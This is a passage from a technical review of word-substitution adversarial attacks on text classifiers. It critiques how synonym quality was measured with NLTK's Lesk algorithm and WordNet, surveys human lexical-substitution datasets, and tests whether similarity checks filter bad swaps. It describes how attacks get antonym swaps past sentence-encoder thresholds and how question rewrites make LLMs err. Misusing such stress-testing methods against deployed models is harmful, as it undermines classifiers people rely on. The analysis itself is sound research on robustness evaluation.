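To separate matched from mismatched synonyms, a program has to work out the sense of each original word. Chiang and Lee say only that they used NLTK for this. NLTK's disambiguation module, by Tan and Milajevs (*Source code for nltk.wsd*), offers only the Lesk algorithm, which TextFlint also uses. The algorithm counts the distinct words that each definition shares with the sentence. *FEWS* (2021), a work on disambiguation with dictionaries, calls this approach "simplified Lesk".

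NLTK's version does not ignore common words or recognise different forms of the same word. As a result, three senses of "bank" tie in the earlier example, "I went to the bank to deposit money", which is also NLTK's standard one. The definition of a bank as a financial institution contains "deposits", which does not match "deposit", so it shares only "the" and "money" with the sentence. The definition of a bank as a money box shares the same two words, and the definition of a bank as a slope in the bend of a road shares "the" and "to".

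The answer then depends on how the software breaks the tie. NLTK's *Sample usage for wsd* gives the money box, as does an older copy of the code hosted by DragonFly BSD, an operating system project. Tan and Milajevs's current code picks the tied sense that WordNet lists first, and its example gives the financial institution. All three examples use the same sentence, and only the rule for ties seems to have changed.

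"World" in the Yushchenko item would probably be assigned the wrong sense as well. The definition of the planet sense shares only the word "the" with the item. WordNet defines another sense as "people in general; especially a distinctive group of people with some shared interest", which shares "in", "a" and "with", so that sense would be chosen instead. "Cosmos" would still correctly count as mismatched, although it would be judged against the wrong sense. But "globe" would also count as mismatched, even though "around the globe" means the same as the original. "Domain", a synonym in the sense about people, would count as matched, but "around the domain" makes no sense here.

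Tests of the algorithm suggest that such mistakes are common. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) compared several systems on 7,253 words whose senses people had already labelled. One was an extended form of Lesk that also uses the definitions of related senses and gives less weight to common words. It scored 48.7% overall and 27.9% on verbs, which had more than ten possible senses on average. Always choosing WordNet's first sense scored 65.2% overall.

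NLTK's simpler version probably does worse than the extended one. *The Role of Conceptual Relations in Word Sense Disambiguation* reports 27.4% accuracy for Lesk on SemCor, a collection of texts with hand-labelled senses, against 70.0% for always choosing the most frequent sense. It also notes that Lesk did much better in another evaluation. Neither evaluation tested NLTK's code, so its accuracy on news items could be between about a quarter and a half.

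### How wrong senses affect the counts

If the program picks the wrong sense of the original word, it will usually classify a good synonym as mismatched. It will classify a bad synonym as matched if the wrong sense happens to be the one that synonym belongs to.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let t be the true share of matched swaps among all synonym swaps, a the program's accuracy, and n the number of senses per word. Suppose that each replacement is a synonym in only one sense, and that the program's errors fall evenly on the wrong senses. Then

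share counted as matched = t · a + (1 − t) · (1 − a) / (n − 1).

In the tests by Raganato and colleagues, words had 5.8 possible senses on average, so take n as 6. For 1,000 synonym swaps, three quite different situations lead to nearly the same count:

| Accuracy | Truly matched | Matched and counted as matched | Mismatched but counted as matched | Total counted as matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
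| 95% | 200 | 190 | 8 | 198 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 27% | 500 | 135 | 73 | 208 |

The main text's figures for PWWS give 212 matched swaps per 1,000 synonyms. If the program used to identify word senses were accurate, about a fifth of the synonyms would have the right sense, but if it were as poor as Lesk was on SemCor, an attack that chose the right sense half the time could produce the same count.

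A program that picked one of six senses at random would count 167 per 1,000 as matched, regardless of how many really matched. The appendix's figures for PWWS work out at 182 per 1,000, which is worryingly close to chance.

The model is crude because words differ in their number of senses, some replacements belong to several synsets, and a word with only one sense cannot have a mismatched synonym. It still shows that the 20.2% figure is much less precise than it looks.

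The broader claim, that PWWS mostly uses synonyms in the wrong sense, is safer because there is reason to expect it even without Lesk. PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense of a word, so if a word has six senses with equally many synonyms, only one candidate in six has the right sense. The attacked texts also contain obvious errors, such as "bailiwick" for "study", that a better program than Lesk would still mark as wrong.

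Disambiguation errors hardly matter for TextFooler and BAE. Even if every synonym TextFooler used had the right sense, matched synonyms would make up only 4.1% of its swaps against BERT. For BAE, the figure would be 2.5%.

Much better disambiguation is now available. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave large language models a word in context and WordNet's list of its senses, and asked them to choose one. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right on 95.6% of 4,861 words. Sorting PWWS's swaps also requires choosing from WordNet's list, which is easier than naming a sense unaided.

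Philippov and colleagues also released a small model that reached 87.4% on an earlier version of the test and costs about 13 cents per million words. At that price, disambiguating the original word in each of the 26,600 PWWS swaps would cost less than one cent in total. Garbled text would not complicate the task, because the model would read the original news items.

A better program would still leave some uncertainty, because the "right" sense is sometimes debatable. The same GPT-5.5 answers were only 85.4% correct when scored against the labels researchers had used for years. Much of the difference came from mistakes in those labels.

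In the test sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" was originally labeled as an investigation, but three professional lexicographers independently decided that it meant a written document. WordNet lists "report" as a synonym of "study" only in the document sense, so replacing "study" with "report" would count as a mismatch under the old label but not under the new one.

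The three lexicographers did not always agree either. They reviewed 363 words whose labels differed from the models' answers, and all three chose the same sense for 124 of the words that stayed in the test. Their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These words were unusually hard, so the figure does not apply to ordinary words.

When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that are close in meaning, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 98.7%. Sorting the PWWS swaps by merged senses would probably move some of them from mismatched to matched. An ordinary reader would accept many of those swaps, because the two senses differ only by a fine dictionary distinction.

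### The size and contents of the "other" group

How the program compares words affects the "other" group more than disambiguation does. WordNet lists nouns in the singular and verbs in their basic form, so a direct lookup can miss a synonym with a different ending. In Chiang and Lee's example, BERT might propose "defines" as a replacement for "sets". WordNet lists "define" as a synonym of "set", but it doesn't list "defines".

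To deal with this, they lemmatised BERT's candidates, reducing each to its dictionary form. They left a candidate unchanged if its dictionary form was already among BERT's 30 predictions, so that forms of the original word would mostly still count as forms. They call this a partial solution.

Chiang and Lee describe the step only for BERT's candidates, and their pseudocode omits it for vector-based candidates and finished swaps. If they did leave it out there, some synonyms were sorted into "other". TextFooler's change of "United States" to "United Nations" may be one of them. "Nation" is a synonym of "state" in the sense of a country, so the swap should count as mismatched, but a program that compares "nations" with WordNet's "nation" will label it "other". Correcting the label would not make the swap any better, since it turns a country into an international organisation.

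Missed endings probably explain at most a small part of a group that contains nine in ten swaps. The printed examples include many replacements that would not be synonyms with any ending. In a story about a pension dispute, "stricken parent firm Federal Mogul" became "bereaved parenting corporations Canada Mogul". BAE changed "painkillers Bextra and Celebrex" to "painkillers used and Celebrex", which deletes the name of a drug.

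Other replacements in the same texts are much closer in meaning to the original words. TextFooler changed cardiovascular "problems" to "woes", and "team" to "squad" in "a second team of rocketeers". WordNet lists "squad" as a synonym of "team" but doesn't list "woes" under "problems", although a reader would have no trouble understanding it.

Chiang and Lee describe the "other" words as mostly unrelated to the originals and invite readers to look through the lists, but they acknowledge that they did not ask people to rate the words. They argue that a word outside WordNet's synonyms is unlikely to preserve the meaning. This depends on how well WordNet covers the replacements that people would accept, which counting with WordNet cannot test.

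## Which replacements people choose themselves

About nine in ten of the words that TextFooler and BAE insert are neither synonyms nor antonyms of the originals in WordNet. Chiang and Lee reject these words because they assume that a word WordNet doesn't list as a synonym is unlikely to keep the meaning. That would be a poor rule if people often chose unlisted words to say the same thing.

Researchers have collected replacements that people choose themselves through the lexical substitution task, in which a person or a program sees a sentence with one word marked and supplies words that could replace it. Diana McCarthy proposed the task in 2002 to test word sense disambiguation without relying on any one dictionary's list of senses. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models*, give the example "Angels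 make a trade to get outfield depth". "Swap", "exchange" and "deal" are good answers, while "skill" and "craft" belong to another sense of "trade". People who have read the sentence can avoid choosing words from the wrong sense without a dictionary.

### Words people supply from memory

The first standard dataset comes from *SemEval-2007 Task 10* (McCarthy and Navigli, 2007) and has ten sentences for each of 201 words. Five native English speakers from the UK read all 2,010 sentences and suggested up to three equally good substitutes for the marked word in each. They could write a phrase if no single word came to mind, or a slightly more general word if it was close in meaning.

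More general words are one kind of good replacement that Chiang and Lee's sorting misses. If "My daughter purchased a new car" is true, it is still true with "vehicle" in place of "car". But "vehicle" is not in any of WordNet's synsets for "car", so the sorting program would put it in the "other" group.

McCarthy and Navigli also measured how many of the annotators' answers a program could find in WordNet. For each marked word, the program listed up to ten candidates. It started with synonyms for the word's first sense, went on to more general or closely related words, and then did the same for the remaining senses. The score for a sentence was

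recall = answers that match a listed candidate / all answers,

with an answer counted once for every annotator who gave it. Suppose that five people replace "happy" with "glad" three times, "merry" twice, and "cheerful" and "jovial" once each. A list that contains only "glad" and "cheerful" scores 4/7, or 57%.

Using WordNet, the program found an average of 29% of the answers, even though it could use more general words. This result overstates the gaps in WordNet because the program did not work out which sense of the word the sentence used, so synonyms of the first sense could fill the list before it reached the right sense.

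McCarthy and Navigli mixed the annotators' answers for 100 sentences with those of competing programs and asked three new people to judge them. The judges rated 37% of the human answers good, 41% reasonable and 22% bad. For the programs, the figures were 9%, 19% and 72%. According to McCarthy, Keller and Navigli's *Getting Synonym Candidates from Raw Data in the English Lexical Substitution Task*, all of these programs took their candidates from hand-made thesauruses. The programs could make ten guesses per sentence in one part of the task, which probably lowered the average quality of their answers, but a thesaurus entry clearly did not guarantee a good replacement.

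CoInCo, a larger dataset from 2014, covers all 15,629 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 2,474 passages. For each word, six annotators each gave up to five replacements that "would not change the meaning". This produced 112,742 different replacements, about seven per word.

Arefyev and colleagues looked up how WordNet relates these replacements to the original words. For nouns, most were either synonyms or co-hyponyms, meaning words that share a more general term, as "car" and "bike" share "vehicle". An expanded version of the study, *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022), reports that a substantial fraction of the human replacements had no direct link to the original, even under a broad definition that included synonyms, terms one step more general or more specific, and co-hyponyms directly under the same term. The search was also broad, because it compared all the senses of both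 words and kept the closest pair, whether or not the sentence used those senses.

Some of the replacements people chose are not in WordNet as the required part of speech. This was true of 18% of the replacements for adjectives and 25% of those for adverbs, but less than 7% of those for nouns and verbs. A few of these are annotators' mistakes, such as replacing the adjective "bright" with the verb "glitter".

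People choose many words that WordNet does not list as synonyms. The relation it lists instead is a poor guide to whether the replacement is good. For example, "bike" is a co-hyponym of "car" and fits the sentence about the daughter's purchase, but it makes the sentence false. TextFooler's change of "Singapore" to "Malaysia" has the same fault.

### Words people accept when they see them

People who answer from memory overlook good words and sometimes write down poor ones. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021), in *Swords*, therefore asked people to judge replacements instead of coming up with their own. For 1,132 marked words from CoInCo, they combined CoInCo's suggestions with entries from Roget's Thesaurus, which gave 68,683 candidates. Judges said whether they would seriously consider using the candidate if they had written the sentence themselves. Each candidate first went to three judges,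 and if at least one said yes, it went to seven more. Lee and colleagues call a candidate acceptable if more than half of its judges said yes.

By this standard, 75.7% of CoInCo's suggestions were unacceptable. The standard is stricter than asking whether a word preserves the meaning, since a writer may reject a word for its tone. But some rejected words do change the meaning. For example, four CoInCo annotators had replaced "man" with "kid" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", and none of the judges would have used it.

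Of the acceptable words, 36% came from both sources, 42.5% only from the thesaurus and 21.5% only from CoInCo's annotators. A rule that rejects every word outside the thesaurus would therefore reject about a fifth of the good replacements. A rule based on WordNet's synonyms would probably reject more, because Roget's lists more words, including over 50 alternatives to "straightforward". Even together, the two sources can miss good replacements. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, suggested "precinct" for "zone" in a sentence about a free-trade area in Dubai. Lee and colleagues consider this a good answer, but it was not among the candidates.

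Their published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often judges accepted each kind of candidate:

| Source of the candidate | Candidates | Acceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoInCo's annotators and the thesaurus | 4,400 | 1,700 | 38% |
| CoInCo's annotators only | 4,900 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Thesaurus only | 59,400 | 2,000 | 3% |

The shares are approximate. Together they imply that judges accepted 29% of CoInCo's suggestions, whereas the 75.7% figure implies 24%.

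Among words that people had suggested, those in the thesaurus were about twice as likely to be acceptable as those outside it. Absence from a thesaurus is therefore evidence against a word, but far from proof that it is wrong. A listing alone is very weak evidence that a word fits a given sentence, because most entries suit some other sentence.

### Replacements that suit the context

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, argue that a good substitute must fit the surrounding words as well as resemble the original, and that a synonym may not fit. They found that both usual ways of getting substitutes from a language model have a drawback. When the original word is hidden, as in BAE, the suggestions may be far from it in meaning. When the word is visible, as in BERT-Attack, they tend to be only close synonyms and other forms of the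 same word.

Their own method, ConCat, combines the two. It gives the language model RoBERTa the complete sentence, such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", followed by the same sentence with "jumped" hidden. RoBERTa then fills the gap using both copies, the first of which still contains the original word.

This does not keep antonyms out. Vladika and colleagues report that the model predicted antonyms or other forms of the original word in a considerable number of cases. They remove these with WordNet and acknowledge that the filter occasionally deletes a suitable word. As they describe it, the filter also deletes WordNet's synonyms and more general terms, which would exclude many of the best answers if they applied it literally.

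ConCat's first choice matched one of the annotators' answers for 21.7% of the SemEval-2007 items and 34.7% of the CoInCo items. An earlier method, which instead partly hides the original word from the model, scored 16.7% and 23.5% when Vladika and colleagues reimplemented it. Its developers had reported 51.1% and 56.3%, but Vladika and colleagues did not have their code and could not reproduce those results. For 53.7% of the SWORDS items, ConCat's top three words included none that at least half the judges had accepted.

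Vladika and colleagues think these low scores are partly due to the answer lists. They asked 21 colleagues to choose between replacements from CoInCo, the earlier method and ConCat in 60 questions. ConCat's suggestions received 43.8% of the choices and CoInCo's received 33.0%. Some choices counted for more than one source because the suggestions were identical. For "It hissed thoughtfully", most respondents preferred ConCat's "whisper", "say" and "mutter" to the annotators' "buzz", "hoot" and "say".

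Half of the questions hid the original word, so respondents could judge only which replacement sounded best. When they could see the original and chose between single words, ConCat led by much more, 61.9% to 25.4%. This result is better evidence that people accept words outside the annotators' lists, although the respondents were close colleagues of the researchers.

A word can suit its context and still change the facts. For the "chips" that a factory produces, ConCat suggested "cells", "processors" and "screens". All three are plausible products, but "screens" changes what the factory makes. The researchers also replaced words throughout AG-News, the news collection behind most of Chiang and Lee's counts, and trained a simple topic classifier on the result. When ConCat replaced every word it could, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 83.0%, while the average cosine similarity between the old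 and new texts dropped to 0.60. Evidently, a text's topic can remain recognizable after replacements change much of what it reports.

### People as attackers

In all these datasets, people were free to choose the word that kept the meaning best. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) instead asked 43 participants to make a RoBERTa sentiment classifier misjudge IMDB film reviews by replacing single words. After each change, participants saw the classifier's new answer and confidence, and colours showed which words influenced the classifier most. They had to keep the meaning and grammar and try at least 15 changes per review.

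The participants fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the 170 reviews. In a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, they had succeeded 86% of the time. Mozes and colleagues ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews, including Genetic, which combines swaps by a process modelled on evolution, and SememePSO, which looks for words that share small units of meaning. New readers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of every text on five-point scales:

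| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average loss of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |

The naturalness column covers only successful texts that kept their sentiment, and the negative figure means readers found Genetic's texts slightly more natural than the originals. None of the differences between people and machines in that column was statistically significant, but the samples were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

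The result for sentiment is more surprising, because people can tell when a review stops being negative, yet about four in ten of their successful texts no longer had their original sentiment. The feedback may explain this. A good sentiment classifier responds to sentiment, so the easiest way to lower its confidence in "negative" is to make the review less negative. One participant, for example, changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies", which weakens the complaint.

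TextFooler's 93% does not show that it kept the meaning any better. In the same review, it replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which turns the insult into praise. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. People needed far fewer queries to the classifier, about 11 per successful text that kept its sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

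### Unlisted words in attacks

The human data disprove the strict rule that any replacement outside WordNet's synonyms is bad. That rule would wrongly reject TextFooler's change of "problems" to "woes", and the "other" group must contain more swaps like it.

But the unlisted words people choose are a poor sample of those an attack chooses. Annotators write down words that seem to mean the same thing, while TextFooler picks words largely for their effect on the classifier. In McCarthy, Keller and Navigli's automatic thesaurus, which relied on similarity of use alone, the closest word to "film" was "video", ahead of "movie". After they added further checks, the program's output still included "red" for "blue" and "go" for "come".

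Even if TextFooler's unlisted words, the "other" group, were as good as the ones CoInCo's annotators thought of, the SWORDS judges would accept only 25% to 30% of them. The share that keep the meaning could be higher, since the judges also rejected words for their style. It could also be lower, since TextFooler makes replacements that no annotator would have chosen, such as "Canada Mogul" for "Federal Mogul".

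Gaps in WordNet do not justify using antonyms or wrong-sense synonyms as replacements, because WordNet does list those words. A more complete dictionary would not make "urge" a correct replacement for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The SWORDS judgements support the objection to wrong-sense synonyms. For "straightforward" in "her straightforward honesty", the thesaurus listed "easy" and "elementary", which are synonyms only in the sense of "simple", and no judge accepted either. Six in ten did accept "uncomplicated", so a word from a neighbouring sense can work in some sentences.

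People who think of replacements from memory can suggest an opposite without noticing. In "We might have a lot of work ahead of us", two of CoInCo's annotators replaced "lot" with "bit", perhaps because people say "a bit of work" as an understatement. Lee and colleagues showed the swap to judges, and none of them would have used it.

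## Whether automatic similarity checks catch bad swaps

An attack tries too many replacements for people to check each one, so most attacks rely on similarity scores. TextFooler, for example, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the original word and its replacement, and at least 0.878 between the old and new texts. Such checks catch bad swaps only if those swaps score lower than good ones.

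### Word vectors

Chiang and Lee tested the word-vector check on words that TextFooler had replaced in AG-News items. For each word, they collected matched-sense synonyms, mismatched-sense synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, along with other forms of the word. They also drew frequent and rare words at random from the news collection. They then measured how close each candidate was to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors, which keep known antonyms apart.

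They report the results as areas under the precision-recall curve. For any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are good, and recall is the share of good words that are accepted. Suppose a list has two good words and two bad ones, and the scores rank them good, bad, good, bad. A threshold that accepts only the top word has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. One that accepts the top three has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The area is roughly the average of the precision at each good word's rank, here (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if both good words were at the top and 0.42 if both were at the bottom.

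Chiang and Lee counted only matched-sense synonyms as good and set them against one kind of bad word at a time:

| Matched-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The 0.5 given as a random detector's score is correct only if the list has as many good words as bad ones. A random ranking has about the same share of good words above any threshold as the whole list does, and that share is its precision. If one word in five is good, a random detector scores about 0.2.

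Chiang and Lee do not describe any step that balances the groups, and the score expected by chance depends on the groups' relative sizes. Among PWWS's swaps, mismatched synonyms outnumbered matched ones by nearly four to one. At that ratio, a random ranking would score 0.21, far below the reported 0.627. For word forms, they treat 0.433 as a sign that forms lie closer to the original word than real synonyms do, because it is below 0.5. But if there were two forms for every matched synonym, chance would be 0.33, and 0.433 would be evidence of the opposite. The antonym result may also be less impressive than it looks, because a random ranking would score 0.9 if matched synonyms outnumbered antonyms nine to one.

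Regardless of the chance level, an area of 0.627 means that, averaged over all levels of recall, more than a third of the accepted synonyms had the wrong sense according to the labels. But the labels come from the same error-prone NLTK program that sorted the attacks' swaps, and no score could do well against labels that are often wrong. Even with correct labels, word vectors could hardly separate senses, because each word has the same vector in every sentence.

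The success with antonyms is partly due to counter-fitting, which had already used WordNet's antonyms. Opposites that WordNet does not list, such as "desolate" for "manned", can still pass a similarity check.

The experiment also leaves out the "other" group, which contains nine in ten of TextFooler's swaps. The random words are the closest thing to that group, but they are much easier to reject. TextFooler considers only the 50 nearest neighbours of each word, so a word drawn at random from the news would rarely be a candidate. A high score against random words is therefore little evidence that a check would catch the loosely related words TextFooler does propose, such as "bereaved" for "stricken".

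### Sentence encoders and swaps of a single type

A sentence encoder, unlike a word vector, processes the words around a swap, so in principle it could detect that "urge" does not fit a review. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a 2018 Google model that most of these attacks use for their sentence check.

The researchers took the positions that TextFooler had changed in each news item and replaced the words there one at a time, in random order, up to a total of ten. Every replacement in a run was of the same type, such as antonyms. After each swap, they compared the 15 words centred on it with the corresponding words in the original, as TextFooler does.

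Similarity scores fell as more words were swapped, but the type of swap made surprisingly little difference. Antonym swaps scored about as high as synonym swaps, and synonyms scored equally high whether or not they matched the original word's sense. Swaps to another form of the same word scored highest. Even when the replacements were random frequent words, the average score stayed roughly above 0.80.

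A score of 0.80 would fail the thresholds of TextFooler (0.878) and BAE (0.936). It would pass those of BERT-Attack (never higher than 0.7) and CLARE (0.7), another attack that takes its candidates from a language model. A more basic problem, which the averages don't show, is that the scores for the different types overlapped heavily after both one swap and eight, so no threshold could have kept the good swaps and removed the bad ones.

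A simple model helps explain the high scores. Suppose that a text's vector were just the sum of its word vectors, all of the same length and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word in 15 with an unrelated word would give a cosine similarity of 14/15, or 0.93, which passes TextFooler's check. Replacing two words would give 0.87 and narrowly fail. Replacing one word in a whole news item of 39 words would give 0.97. Real encoders are more complicated, but Chiang and Lee did find much higher scores when they compared whole texts.

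TextAttack's version of BAE compares each new text with the text just before the latest swap, not with the original, so small changes can add up. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees. If two swaps each just pass and move the text's vector in the same direction, the result is 41 degrees from the original, a similarity of 0.75. A third such swap would lower the similarity to 0.47.

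Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with four other encoders. Two small ones, tuned on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, gave antonym swaps lower scores than synonym swaps on average, but at least one of them still could not separate matched from mismatched synonyms very well. Two stronger general-purpose encoders behaved much like USE, although one was trained on a billion text pairs and the other was the best model in its software library at the time.

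One of the small encoders that did better with antonyms has a warning on its download page that its vectors are of low quality. An encoder can evidently be good at general tasks, such as finding related documents, but poor at detecting antonyms.

The results for antonyms are stronger evidence than those for senses, because an antonym listed in WordNet is nearly always a bad replacement, whichever sense the program chose. But if the NLTK program often picked the wrong sense, both groups of synonyms contained many right-sense and many wrong-sense words, and even a perfect encoder would have given the two groups similar scores.

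### Antonyms chosen to pass the check

An attack searches for texts that pass the similarity check, so average scores for random swaps understate the risk that bad swaps get through. Some of the texts it finds will pass only because the similarity model is wrong. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) calls these texts second-order examples, whether or not they also fool the classifier. First-order examples fool the classifier while keeping the original meaning.

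Morris attacked the similarity checks directly to find out how easy they are to fool. The attack replaced words with their WordNet antonyms and succeeded if it changed at least three words while keeping the similarity score above a set threshold. It used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to reject antonyms that were much less likely in the sentence than the original word. The search kept several partly altered texts at once, which makes it better at finding rare combinations.

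In one example, two substitutions turned "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down". USE gave the pair a similarity of 0.93, above TextFooler's threshold and just below BAE's. When asked whether the sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side", the victim classifier changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". The new answer is correct, but an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would record it as an error. In a film review, the attack replaced "please", "love" and "young" with "displease", "hate" and "old", and the similarity was still 0.92.

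Morris then ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, using the same similarity models as checks, and plotted its successes against those of the antonym attack as the threshold varied. The area under this curve gives a score for each check:

score = area / (highest success rate of the synonym attack × highest success rate of the antonym attack).

A score of 1 would mean that some threshold accepts every successful synonym text and no antonym text. A score of 0.5 would mean that every threshold accepts equal shares of both. The table gives the range across three classifiers for each set of texts. BERTScore, the other check in the comparison, uses BERT's vectors to match the individual words of two texts.

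| Texts | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.678 to 0.730 | 0.569 to 0.590 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.423 to 0.511 | 0.290 to 0.407 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.383 to 0.466 | 0.382 to 0.448 |

USE did better than BERTScore for all nine classifiers, although for one the difference was only 0.001. But on film reviews, all but one of the scores are below 0.5. Relative to their maximum, texts with three antonyms passed the check sooner than the successful synonym attacks did. That is a poor result for sentiment tasks, where an antonym is most likely to change the correct label.

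Morris is more optimistic and infers that most successes in published attacks may be genuine classifier errors, because the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given threshold. That inference seems too strong. Like PWWS, the synonym attack used every WordNet sense of a word, so many of its successes probably contain wrong-sense synonyms. The antonym attack needed three words whose listed antonyms were also plausible according to GPT-2. Many sentences do not have three such words, so the attack could fail on them however weak the check was.

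A simpler test in the same paper avoids both problems. Morris took 1,000 short sentences and made versions of each by replacing 10% to 50% of the words with either synonyms or antonyms. The measure this time was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen synonym version scores higher than a randomly chosen antonym version. Chance level is 0.5 regardless of the proportion of synonym to antonym versions. USE scored 0.635 and BERTScore 0.710, so the synonym version scored higher only about two times in three.

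The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scored 0.827 at recognising duplicate Quora questions, which different people had phrased in their own words. It scored only 0.608 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Word-substitution attacks produce pairs like those in PAWS, because they leave most of the original text unchanged.

### Scores that rise with human approval

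The best evidence for similarity scores comes from critics of the attacks. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers 400 swaps in context, 100 from each of four attacks, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree") on a seven-point scale. The share of valid swaps rose with both word-vector similarity and USE similarity.

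Yet the attack with the strictest sentence check received the worst ratings:

| Attack | Lowest USE similarity allowed | Average rating (1 to 7) | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| PWWS | no check | 2.70 | 13% |

PWWS, which has no similarity check, did better than BAE. This cannot be because small changes add up in BAE, since the workers judged one swap at a time. The percentages imply that only about 47 of the 400 swaps were valid, so exactly how approval varies with the scores is uncertain.

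A similarity score can be higher on average for good substitutes and still be a poor filter, because the share of accepted words that are good also depends on the share of proposed words that are good. Suppose an attack proposes 1,000 words, of which 50 are good, and a threshold accepts 90% of the good words and 30% of the bad ones. It accepts 45 good words and 285 bad ones. Good words make up 14% of the accepted words and under 1% of the rejected ones, so the score is related to quality, but six in seven accepted words are still bad. If 500 of the 1,000 words had been good, the same threshold would have accepted 450 good words and 150 bad ones, and three quarters of the accepted words would have been good.

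BAE is probably close to the first case, since the words BERT predicts for a hidden position often change the meaning. Hauser and colleagues conclude that taking 48 or 50 candidates from a language model does not work without an additional check on word similarity. TextFooler takes its candidates from neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, so they are better even before any sentence check.

Hauser and colleagues point out that the much stricter similarity thresholds Morris and colleagues recommend, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, would also reject swaps that the workers had accepted.

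### Opposites in recent models

Newer embeddings, the vectors that such models produce, still have this problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, tested models ranging from the older word2vec and GloVe to two commercial ones from OpenAI on a standard collection of synonym and antonym pairs covering more than 9,000 words. The antonym pairs had much the same distribution of similarity scores as the synonym pairs.

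Luisto starts from a linguist's definition on which antonyms share every relevant property except one, which helps explain their high similarity scores. If a vector recorded 100 properties, each as +1 or −1, two antonyms would agree on 99 of them, and their cosine similarity would be (99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98. Two near-synonyms that differ in five minor properties, such as formality, would score only (95 − 5) / 100 = 0.90. The antonyms would score higher because cosine similarity gives every property the same weight.

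The vectors do contain the information needed to tell the pairs apart. Luisto trained a small neural network on vectors from the larger OpenAI model, and it correctly classified 85% of new pairs whose words had not appeared in the training pairs. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was only 64%. Reducing the OpenAI vectors to two dimensions before classification raised accuracy to 97%, but this method has to process all the test pairs together, so it could not check swaps one at a time during an attack.

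Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found a similar gap inside language models. They took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of five relations (synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words) and put them into neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the relation from a model's internal activations.

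In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the best probe recognised 98% of the antonym pairs, compared with 73% in GPT-2 and 68% in Pythia-70M, the smallest model. Cosine similarity between the words' activations barely distinguished synonyms, antonyms and random pairs. In GPT-2 and Llama, all three had nearly identical scores after the first layers, with only a slight difference returning at Llama's last layer.

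A further experiment by Diera and Scherp suggests why. They used a sparse autoencoder to break Llama's activations down into 32,768 separate features, then switched off the 256 that mattered most to the antonym probe. The probe stopped detecting 62% of the antonym pairs, while switching off 256 random features had less than a tenth of the effect. A score that averages over everything can easily miss a relation that depends on under 1% of the features.

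A probe could therefore replace cosine similarity as a filter for antonyms. But the best probe for synonyms in Llama recognised only 74% of them, so an attack that accepted only recognised synonyms would lose about a quarter of its good candidates. Diera and Scherp studied ordinary language models, not the sentence encoders that attacks use.

Neither their work nor Luisto's tests word senses. Both use word pairs taken out of context, where "recommend" and "urge" simply count as synonyms.

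### Language models as judges of equivalence

Another option is to ask a language model directly whether two texts mean the same thing. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that this check should test for equivalence rather than similarity, because a question asking for p in "24 = 2p" is very similar to one asking for p in "24 = 3p" but has a different answer. They require each question to entail the other, and the new one must not add information, leave out anything essential, change the meaning or change the correct answer.

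Liang and colleagues' attack rewrites multiple-choice questions until a language model gets them wrong. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, rejects any rewrite that breaks one of the conditions. Liang and colleagues also give the judge the correct answer to the original question to make its task easier.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use similar conditions. They attack models that answer questions from a supplied document, changing only the wording of the question to try to make the answer depart from the document. Their judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

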